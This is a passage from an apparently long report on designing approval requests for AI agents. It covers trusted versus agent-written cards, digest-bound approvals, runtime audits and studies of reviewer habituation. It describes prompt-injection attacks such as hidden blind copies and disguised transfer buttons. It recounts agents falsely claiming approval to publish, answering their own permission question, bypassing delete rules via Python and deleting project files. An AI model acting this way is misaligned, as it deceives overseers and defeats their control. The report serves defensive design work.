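- offer clear ways to decline and to cancel
- let users review and change their answers before sending a form
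- show the full web address and get consent before opening it, without fetching the page in advance
- open the page in a way that prevents both the client and the model from reading what the user types

Servers must use a web page to collect passwords, access keys and payment credentials. Clients should highlight the domain, warn about suspicious addresses and avoid clickable links in form text. According to Vercel's developer guide, the choice between a form and a web page depends in practice on which ones a client supports.

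The June 2025 version of Anthropic's protocol only recommended naming the server, but by November 2025 the protocol required it. It still doesn't prescribe a layout, so a client could probably comply by showing the name in small grey text. Putting the name in the heading of every request would be clearer.

The server also writes the message explaining why it needs the information, so a request has two authors. The client should separate its own heading, such as "Calendar server asks:", from the server's message below it. The client should do the same for requests from subagents and the harness. If only some requests name their sender, overseers have no reason to suspect one that doesn't.

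The log needs equally careful wording. In response to a request to open a web page, MCP's "accept" means only that the user agreed to open it, and the client doesn't learn directly whether they finished there. MCP also distinguishes "decline" from "cancel", which covers closing the dialog without choosing. A log that recorded a closed dialog as a refusal would attribute a decision to the user that they hadn't made.

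An accurate name can still mislead. Thompson and colleagues describe a researcher who registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in a different state from the payments company of the same name, then obtained a certificate for it. They also showed people login pages with the wrong country code beside the company's name, and at most 8% of any group mentioned anything odd about it. In another of their surveys, 1,180 Americans saw a Google sign-in page at a tinyurl.com address, and 85% identified the site as Google. Six other ways of displaying the address did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in. *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that people were confident they could identify a site from its address, but that disguised addresses could fool them.

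Agent interfaces have an advantage over browsers here, because a user or administrator usually connects each tool server in advance. The client can show the name that person chose instead of the one the server supplies. But nobody can tell from that name whether an attacker has since taken over the server.

### Using a separate screen or device

Operating systems have long had to protect login screens from imitation. Windows reserves Ctrl+Alt+Delete as a secure attention key, a key combination that the operating system handles itself and ordinary programs cannot intercept. A program can imitate the login screen, but a person who presses those keys before typing a password reaches the real one. This protection fails if a false login screen leaves out that step and the person doesn't notice it is missing.

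When a program requests administrator rights, Windows by default dims the screen and asks for permission on a separate "secure desktop", where ordinary programs cannot draw. A malicious program can imitate the dimmed screen, but clicking "Yes" on the imitation grants no rights, though a password typed into it could still be stolen.

A separate screen is especially useful with agents that operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, because they could click an approval button themselves. The harness should put the button where the agent can neither see nor press it. MCP follows a similar principle for web pages. On an iPhone, for example, its specification recommends a browser view whose contents the surrounding app cannot inspect.

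The harness can send approval requests for the most serious actions, such as large payments or permanent deletions, to a separate device such as the overseer's phone. A web page open on the agent's computer cannot draw on the phone's screen, and an agent without access to the phone cannot approve the request itself. But if the harness forwards the agent's own description of the action, the overseer may trust a false description more because it arrived through a secure channel. Attackers can also send messages to phones, so the overseer should approve requests only in the harness's own app, never through a link in a text message.

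## Building the approval request

Putting the approval button on a separate screen or phone stops the agent from pressing it, but the agent may still have written the text that the overseer reads before approving. In the magazine session, the main agent wrote "Proofreading is complete and publication has been approved. Deploy the article?" The overseer would see the same question even if the tool call deployed a different version of the article or the whole website.

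*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 21 production systems and lists 15 that pause during a run to request approval, mostly for a single command or call.

### Narrated and trusted cards

A narrated card is an approval request whose text the agent writes. A trusted card is one that trusted code generates from the action itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares the two using an email as the example. A user asks an agent to send the file report.txt to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, prepares the email but adds a blind copy to an outside address. Its description of the email is accurate but omits the blind copy.

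The narrated card contains only the agent's description. The trusted card has both addresses in its heading, a risk line with the number of recipients, and a list of every argument in the call, including the blind-copy field. The agent's description appears at the bottom, in a box labelled "untrusted".

Fifteen language models acted as the approver, as a model already does for some deployed agents. All 15 approved the narrated card and refused the trusted one. One model approved the narrated card because "The action matches the user's request exactly", then refused the trusted card because the user had never asked for the extra recipient. Its first answer was reasonable, since nothing on the narrated card revealed that recipient.

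Web pages can mislead an approver in the same way. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a browser agent to save a money transfer as a draft. The page has a single button labelled "Save draft", but pressing it sends 5,000 to a stranger. An approval request based on the button's label would look harmless. The paper's software takes the recipient and amount from the form that the browser is about to submit, so the approval card shows a transfer.

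An agent can also ask for permission in the chat and wait for a "yes". This is weaker than either card because anyone who can post in the chat can answer, including the agent. Claude answered its own question this way when it published Dwyer's draft.

### From the tool call to the approval

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design in which a gateway, a program on a separate machine, stands between the agent and its tools. The agent can't send an email or a payment except through the gateway. An action that needs approval goes through these steps:

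1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call and, if it likes, an explanation.
2. The gateway turns the call into an effect descriptor, a structured record of what the call would do. It contains the tool, the kind of effect (such as send, pay or delete), every argument with its type, everything the action would reach (recipients, accounts, files and web addresses), the user, the agent, the session and an expiry time. The agent's explanation is not part of it.
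3. The gateway computes a digest of the descriptor: *h* = SHA-256(canonical JSON of the descriptor).
4. The gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.
5. The gateway draws the card from the stored descriptor and shows it on the user's phone.
6. If the user approves, the phone signs a challenge that contains *h*.
7. The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and executes the stored descriptor.

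JSON is a common text format for structured data, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Two programs can write the same data in JSON with different spacing or field order, which would give different digests. Canonical JSON allows only one way to write the data. The gateway also standardises the values first, for example by putting email addresses in lower case and writing out file paths in full.

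In the email example, adding the blind copy changes the descriptor's digest, so an approval for the email to the boss alone doesn't work for the email with the copy.

The challenge *c* contains more than the digest:

*c* = SHA-256(canonical JSON of {version tag, *h*, approval identifier, random value, grant digest})

The identifier and the random value tie the signature to one request, so nobody can reuse it for a second identical payment. The grant digest is empty unless the user has ticked "allow similar", which extends the approval to later actions of the same kind. The phone signs *c* with a passkey, a private key held on the user's device. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature later.

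Once the descriptor is stored, the agent cannot change the action between approval and execution, because the gateway runs its own copy. After the user approves, the agent sends back the identifier. If it also sends new arguments, the gateway compares digests and refuses the call if they differ. These steps add only a few milliseconds of computing time.

A valid signature still doesn't prove that the user saw the action, because the phone's authenticator signs the challenge without displaying it. Kodathala and colleagues analysed several designs with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs of security properties and for attacks that break them. For a narrated card, it proved that the user's device had signed the exact action, but found an attack in which the person had approved something else. The proofs for the trusted card depend on three assumptions:

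- The person decides from the card's trusted fields.
- Nobody else can register a passkey in the user's name first.
- The page that draws the card shows the same action that it asks the phone to sign.

When the researchers removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack.

*Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, has the browser show the payment details in its own dialog and include them in the data the user signs, where a website's code cannot alter them. The standard applies only to payments, so an agent that deploys web pages would need an equivalent.

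The log also has to show exactly what the reviewer approved. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that an entry recording only that Alice approved does not identify the file, the steps or the version of the policy she approved. Its design stores each approval as a record linked to the evidence the reviewer saw. The digest *h* can provide part of that link.

### The precedent in payment rules

European payment law requires a similar link. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 EU regulation, requires a payment service to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and a change to either must invalidate it. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the named payees. The service must also protect the information it shows the payer from tampering.

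The rule is called dynamic linking. The regulation's preamble, available from EUR-Lex, justifies it by the higher risk of fraud in remote payments. The EU is now revising its payment law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on the new rules on 29 October 2026.

If a fraudster persuades a customer to read out a general login code, the fraudster can use it for any payment. A code linked to a specific payment works only for the one the customer saw. A general "yes" to an agent has the same weakness as the login code, because it isn't tied to a particular action.

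Amount and payee describe most of what matters about a payment, but most agent actions need a fuller description. An email, for example, can do harm through its subject, body, attachment or extra recipients. Kodathala and colleagues tested an approval card that showed only payee and amount. Their simulated approver read the prominent fields and missed differences at assumed rates. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with this card and 6% with the full one, even though the agent described its actions truthfully.

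### What the card should show

Kodathala and colleagues' card follows six rules, each of which defends against a way of hiding or disguising an action:

- List every recipient, account, web address and file path in the heading, so that none can hide in a minor field.
- Put values in quotation marks and show their types, so that two different actions never produce the same card.
- Replace invisible characters with visible marks, and shorten long values with a control to expand them.
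- Keep argument names chosen by the agent in their own section, where they cannot pass for the card's labels.
- Flag any command that contains program code to run.
- Collapse the agent's explanation and label it untrusted.

The second rule can fail in software that people already use. The researchers tested elicitation, the Model Context Protocol feature that lets a tool server request information from the user. A server sent two requests, one for a payment of 10 and one for 10,000 to a different account. The requests were byte-for-byte identical because the server had written the message and left out the details. The user accepted both. Elicitation was not designed to approve specific actions, so a client shouldn't treat an accepted form as permission to pay.

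Irshad and colleagues' card also shows where the values came from. If the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, the card attributes them to the web page and displays a warning. The software checks this by comparing the values with the user's instruction, so it can miss a paraphrase or flag a legitimate recipient whom the user only implied. "Deny" is the most prominent button. Just before the browser submits the form, the software compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones and cancels the action if either has changed.

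In a test with 24 scenarios, 68% to 100% of attacks succeeded without the card, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. The agent finished 78% of legitimate tasks. Programs stood in for the human approver, so these figures show whether the card contained the right evidence, not whether people would use it.

A card should also name the version of whatever the action affects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system in which an approval lapses if the target, value, revision or task state changes. If an approval to publish an article didn't name the revision, it would still be valid after someone rewrote the article.

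In the interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted to know whether an action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A card can address all of this with further fields that quote the user's instruction, describe how to reverse the action, and link to the log.

### Results with forged descriptions

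The largest test of the two cards used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks and malicious instructions. Kodathala and colleagues paired user tasks with attacks in 609 combinations. In each, the agent requested the malicious action but described the next step of the user's task. Two programs acted as approvers. One compared whatever the card showed with the task, and the other accepted the agent's text as true whenever the card included any.

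| Simulated approver | Narrated card | Trusted card | Trusted card without the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the card with the task | 54% of attacks succeeded | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The 3% in the first row were all actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The second row is an important qualification, because an approver who reads only the agent's explanation gains nothing from accurate fields above it.

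The 15 language models then judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. They caught 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted card. The worst model with the card caught 90%, compared with 52% for the best model with the description.

Even in the description, the models caught 96% of web addresses with look-alike letters, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address there. On the trusted card, the hardest attacks to catch were plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped, but the models still caught 88% of them.

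The trusted card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none from the description. This was mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real reports and messages, which the models cited in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. This flaw in the test cannot explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% even if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss. A card that shows more of an action gives the approver more to object to, so it should display message bodies the way the user expects to see them.

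All the approvers in these tests were simulated. One compared every field perfectly, which no person does, and the others made mistakes at rates the researchers chose. The results show what information each card makes available to a careful reader, but not how often a human overseer would catch the blind copy.

### Experiments with people

Two experiments did use people, and their results are much less encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers did a coding task. Partway through the task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated approver blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its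 product works. Still, the prompt showed the real command, so accurate text alone was not enough to make most testers refuse. Some may have been tired of prompts or in a hurry.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what a card should contain besides the action in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to save the individual invoice lines in report.csv and then request permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient are correct, so a trusted card drawn from this call alone would look fine. Only someone who knows what the user said and how the agent made the file can see the problem.

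Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each person used one of four interfaces:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
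| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last interface quoted the user's restriction and listed the exact action. Above the buttons, it displayed a single statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The interface linked to the events this statement was based on, but did not indicate whether the action would break the restriction.

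Exact arguments helped people far less than the trusted card had helped the language models, partly because two-thirds of the unsafe requests were harmful only in combination with earlier steps. After statistical adjustment, people approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the last interface than with the log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

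### Keeping or removing the agent's explanation

The strongest evidence for removing the explanation is that doing so cut the error rate of the simulated approver that believed it from 54% to 5%. That approver was an extreme case, and it acted as if it had read the explanation, even though the reference card collapses the text by default and some people would never open it. Nobody has measured how many overseers resemble this approver.

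The explanation did little harm to the language models' decisions when the trusted fields were present. Removing it changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. Kodathala and colleagues also cite a study by Za and colleagues in which agents' justifications made monitoring models more likely to approve forbidden actions. The trusted fields may have counteracted this effect.

In Claude Code, Anthropic shows its automated approver the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but withholds Claude's own messages and tool results. This removes the most obvious way for an agent to persuade the approver, but also the context that might explain an unusual call.

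If an agent asks to delete a folder, the overseer may reasonably want to know why, and an explanation can tell them. Without one, they might refuse a useful action or search the trace for the reason. Some of the models refused harmless requests slightly more often without the explanation. For one of Qwen's models, the refusal rate rose from 5% to 18%, although none of the paired comparisons was statistically significant.

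The harness can supply much of this context instead, by quoting the user's instruction, listing the earlier steps that produced a file, and showing what has changed since the last approval. Hossain and colleagues built their consequence statements this way, using a monitor that records which files and messages each new file came from. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported missing evidence for the other six. A false statement from trusted code could mislead an overseer more than one from the agent, so the card should link each statement to its evidence and mark where evidence is missing.

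For serious actions such as payments, deletions and publication, it therefore seems best to leave the agent's explanation off the card and have the harness supply the context. The overseer can still read the agent's reasons in the trace, under the agent's name. For routine actions, a collapsed explanation is a reasonable compromise. If an action makes sense only with the agent's explanation, the overseer should verify that explanation before approving.

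### Second devices, standing approvals and floods

Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the phone over the same trusted card shown without a signature on the agent's own computer. The results matched in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. But the simulated attacker never controlled the computer's display, so the experiments didn't test the phone's main advantage. A phone is worth the inconvenience if malware or the agent might take over the computer, or if someone may later need proof of the approval. A team that has to choose should first make sure the card is accurate.

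The other three comparisons differed because only the phone version offered "allow similar", a standing approval that fixes the recipients, accounts and paths and lets only a capped amount and some free text vary. It helped the simulated approver that read the prominent fields, cutting the success rate of attempts to message a new recipient from 20% to zero. But for an approver that sometimes approved without reading, success rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless tap also covered later actions. The option therefore shouldn't be preselected, and the card should list the option's limits next to it.

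Even an accurate card may not stop an attack if the agent can keep asking. The researchers had an agent send up to 30 different malicious requests in one session. With no limits, at least one always got through. Their gateway then allowed one open card per session and six calls a minute, and locked the agent out after three refusals. The attack still succeeded in 45–60% of trials, because each remaining card gave the approver another chance to make a mistake. If an overseer has just refused two similar requests, the third card should show those refusals.

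### Approval in ten agent runtimes

A runtime is the software library a developer uses to build and run an agent. Kodathala and colleagues audited the approval features of ten runtimes. They ran test programs against nine and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. The table shows whether someone could change an action after its approval, and whether one approval could authorise the same action twice.

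| Runtime | Action can change after approval | Approval can work twice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | After a rollback |
| AutoGen, approval of code | No | No |
| MCP Python SDK | No | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Only through its stored session data | After a rollback |
| LangGraph | Yes | After a rollback |
| Agno | Yes | After a rollback |
| Pydantic AI | Yes | After a rollback |
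| CrewAI, approval before a tool call | Yes, through a later script | No |
| OpenClaw | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| smolagents | No approval feature | No approval feature |

A rollback restores a run to an earlier saved state. If that state was saved before the runtime used the approval, the action can run again. The approvals have no expiry time or random value of their own to prevent this.

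In LangGraph and Agno, the runtime executes whatever arguments are in its saved state when the run resumes. A reviewer could therefore reply "approve" and the runtime could execute different arguments from the ones the reviewer saw. This problem had already been reported in Agno versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9, and the researchers reproduced it in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested.

None of the runtimes the researchers could test for flooding limited the number of approval requests, and in five of them an agent could raise 20 in a single turn. The researchers judged that no runtime produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify. Runtimes that pass structured arguments leave the developer to design the approval card, and only OpenClaw includes one that reveals invisible characters and limits length.

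A careful developer can fix many of these problems by rendering the approval card from the arguments, giving each approval a random value, and letting only a trusted service resume a run. The table describes each library's built-in feature, which may change in new releases. The table doesn't cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, which the researchers did not test.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI without access to their code. The agents tended either to interrupt the user often or to leave the decision to a model that the user could neither inspect nor control. A designer who buys an agent may therefore have little say over the approval card and should find out who writes its text before relying on it.

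### The card for the publishing session

The main agent's request to deploy the harbour article had the agent's sentence and nothing else. A trusted card could look like this:

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Heading | Deploy "Harbour article" to the magazine's public website |
| Requested by | Main agent, 10:10 |
| Version | Saved at 10:03, digest 3e71 (show changes from the original) |
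| Pages affected | 1 new page: magazine.example/harbour |
| User's instruction | "Proofread this, do not publish" (typed, 10:00). The user has sent no messages since |
| Undoing it | You can remove the page, but readers may already have seen or copied it |
| Buttons | **Don't deploy** (selected) / Deploy this version once |

The rows about the action come from the effect descriptor, and the user's instruction comes from the log. None of the text comes from the agent, so the false claim that somebody approved publication doesn't appear on the card. An overseer who wants to know why the agent asked can open the trace and follow the claim back to the subagent's report and the port authority's notice. The card shows the deployment next to the user's instruction and leaves the overseer to judge whether the deployment breaks it.

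The descriptor includes the digest of the article's text, so any edit after 10:10 changes *h* and invalidates the approval. A new message from the user should also cancel the card, even if the article hasn't changed, because the user might have written "wait".

If the overseer is a colleague who has no right to lift the user's ban, the harness should replace the "Deploy" button with "Ask the user".

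The row for affected pages is the hardest to get right. Many deployment tools publish every saved change to a website, so a call that names one article could also publish someone else's unfinished page. The harness should do a trial run first and list every page that would change. If the tool can't do a trial run, the row should read "Other pages may change", because a card listing only the article would be as incomplete as the agent's description of the email.

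## Deciding when to ask the overseer

A trusted card is useful only if the overseer reads it. In the magazine session, the harness could have asked permission for every spelling correction and for each of the twelve pages the subagent opened. The request to deploy the article would then have followed dozens of harmless ones, and the overseer might have approved it out of habit. A designer therefore has to decide which actions require the overseer's approval and how to handle the rest.

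### How attention declines

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An overseer who answers email while an agent runs is in that position.

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice. In the magazine session, an overseer would make an error of omission by not noticing the deployment because no request appeared, and an error of commission by approving it because the agent mentioned an approval.

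Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. Accountability looks more promising. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

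Even someone who thinks the agent is unreliable can become habituated and stop reading a dialog after seeing it forty times. The remedy for habituation is therefore to make fewer requests, whereas independent evidence on the card helps against automation bias.

### Reviewers of agents' code

The longest record of people approving agents' work comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. A reviewer can approve a change, request corrections or only comment, so approval rates are well below 100% even when few reviewers object.

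| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. The rise in approvals was smaller between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

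Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this pattern. The obvious alternative is that the agents' code improved, since all four main agents received updates that year. Several of the study's checks address this alternative, but they are less decisive than they first appear.

Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become lenient about everything. But the same contrast would appear if the agents' code had improved. The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed flat, but that is weak evidence about their quality.

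A stronger check used a separate statistical model for each reviewer to predict approval from the date and the number of reviews they had done. Experience predicted approval, while the date hardly did. If the code had simply improved, the date should have mattered more. However, a reviewer's experience grows over time, and the median reviewer had done only 17 reviews, so the models cannot separate the effects of experience and date very well.

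The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues interpret this as less inspection, but it could also reflect better code, since reviewers mostly comment on problems. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue got longer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality, so the study shows that reviewers changed their behaviour but not that their decisions got worse.

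Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids this problem because the commands it tested were clearly dangerous whenever they appeared, so improving code cannot explain any drop in refusals. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation may not explain the whole drop, since testers who got through that many prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

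### Careful with code, quick with actions

People who review an agent's code carefully may pay much less attention to its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said so, which was not significantly different.

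An action can do harm without changing the code, such as by deleting data or exposing a password when it reads a file. Developers were most casual about access to the internet, external services and connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files.

Developers who knew of problems with agents tended to review actions less carefully. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven action types, so high stakes alone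 don't seem to make people careful.

These habits are self-reported, and "at least one of seven" is an easy threshold to reach. Some quick approvals may also have been sensible. The more useful finding for a designer is about diffs, which show line by line what changed and so give people something concrete to check. Developers who inspected them were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action with little scrutiny.

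*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, including confirmed losses, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched approval off or allowed everything, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide; some reports fell into both groups. One prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

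The 105 cases are therefore poor evidence that people stop reading prompts, since most of these users had no prompt to read. They do show what can happen when people turn off all prompts because there are too many. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often approval works. Faults in the harness contributed to 218 reports and the model's mistakes to 168, so a more attentive user would have been only part of the solution.

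### What experienced users do

Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's steps compared with 5% for new users.

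Anthropic considers this a change of strategy. Users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request, while users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. On this view, experienced users now monitor the agent instead of making dozens of small decisions, which may be a better use of their attention.

The same figures could also mean that users have become less vigilant. Experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of steps, and the data do not show whether they interrupt the right ones. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user who is good at noticing when an agent is heading in the wrong direction can still miss a harmful command that finishes in a second.

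Other causes may contribute. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the tool more than those who gave up. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's report as reproduced in The Greek Courier, also notes that Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so some users may simply have been changing the settings to suit themselves.

Each reading could be true of a different kind of risk. Monitoring works for mistakes that develop slowly and that the user can reverse, such as an overcomplicated design. It cannot protect against a deployment or a leaked password, because the harm happens before the user interrupts. An interface that lets users switch to monitoring should therefore still ask them before the agent deploys anything or takes an action that could expose a password.

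### What people look at

*Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of software practitioners' permission decisions, found that 48% of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they skimmed them. About 32% checked the named file, 25% focused on the command or title, and 21% approved by default. The respondents were probably less careful than they reported, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

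In all, 77% of people said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they didn't expect. People were also more willing to grant access when it was clearly limited (81%) or the agent worked in an isolated environment (82%). Two-thirds were less willing when an action didn't fit the task. A card should therefore put the affected file and the kind of effect where a skimming reader will see them, and the harness should interrupt only for unusual requests.

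A third of the respondents admitted they became less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then stopped caring because the requests all looked similar. Deadlines also made people less careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a user has clicked "allow" ten times, the harness can offer to create a rule, but it shouldn't create one automatically.

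In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when their instructions were ambiguous. A permission system that classifies only tools and commands can easily miss ambiguity, because a safe command can still result from a misread instruction.

### When a request is worth the interruption

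The number of requests matters because each one interrupts the overseer. Let *p* be the probability that the user would not want an action, *h* the harm such an action would do, *d* the probability that the overseer would catch such an action if asked, and *k* the burden of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when *pdh* is greater than *k*.

Permission systems usually estimate *p* and *h*, but *d* also changes during the session. If it falls from 17% to 5%, as it did among Anthropic's testers, the same request prevents less than a third as much harm. A needless request takes a few seconds and may also reduce the value of later ones. Making an action reversible lowers *h*. An automated check doesn't need the overseer's attention unless it stops something, so it usually makes sense to run one before asking a person.

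### Standing rules

A standing rule lets the harness allow or block future actions of a certain kind. Users often create one by choosing "don't ask again". According to Anthropic, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users in June 2026 had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands. Most of these rules were very broad. Some, for example, allowed anything run through Python, which amounts to allowing almost any command.

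Rules that match the text of a command are unreliable because many commands can have the same effect. Zhong and colleagues found agents using Python to delete files after a rule had blocked the usual delete command. In one of their examples, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt showed a long shell script and an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Choosing that option would have allowed edits to other files as well.

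A rule that specifies an effect and a location, such as "edit files in the articles folder", is easier to understand and harder to get around. It should normally expire when the task ends. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

In the trace, an action that ran under a rule needs a label such as "Allowed by rule: edit files in articles folder (set by user, 09:40)". The user wrote the rule but did not see this action, so the interface can reserve the word "approved" for a person's decision about a specific action. Clicking the label should show the rule, how many times it has applied, and a button to remove it.

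### Rules that users write in advance

Writing rules before the agent starts should let people decide calmly, without a prompt interrupting them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and the paperwork afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went further than the user had asked, for example by buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

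One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight run and passing ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

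| Result | Decided on every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through and felt about equally in control.

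Most of the rules postponed the decision, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 at the time and only 15 ran automatically. The rules removed seven requests per person but did not reliably save time over 18 actions.

Why people approved more after writing rules is unclear. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risk. Part of the difference in the table's last row comes from selection, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no requests about it, leaving the more permissive people to answer. Selection cannot explain why the group blocked less overall.

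The experiment has other limits. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and no real money or messages were at risk. Some approvals may also have been reasonable. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, perhaps because they wanted the call. But this group had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions, including permanently deleting an old timesheet (59%, compared with 35% in the group that decided on every action).

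An interface that offers such rules should explain that choosing "ask" postpones the decision. It could also encourage firm choices by making the categories narrower, because "never spend more than $20 without asking" is easier to commit to than "never spend money".

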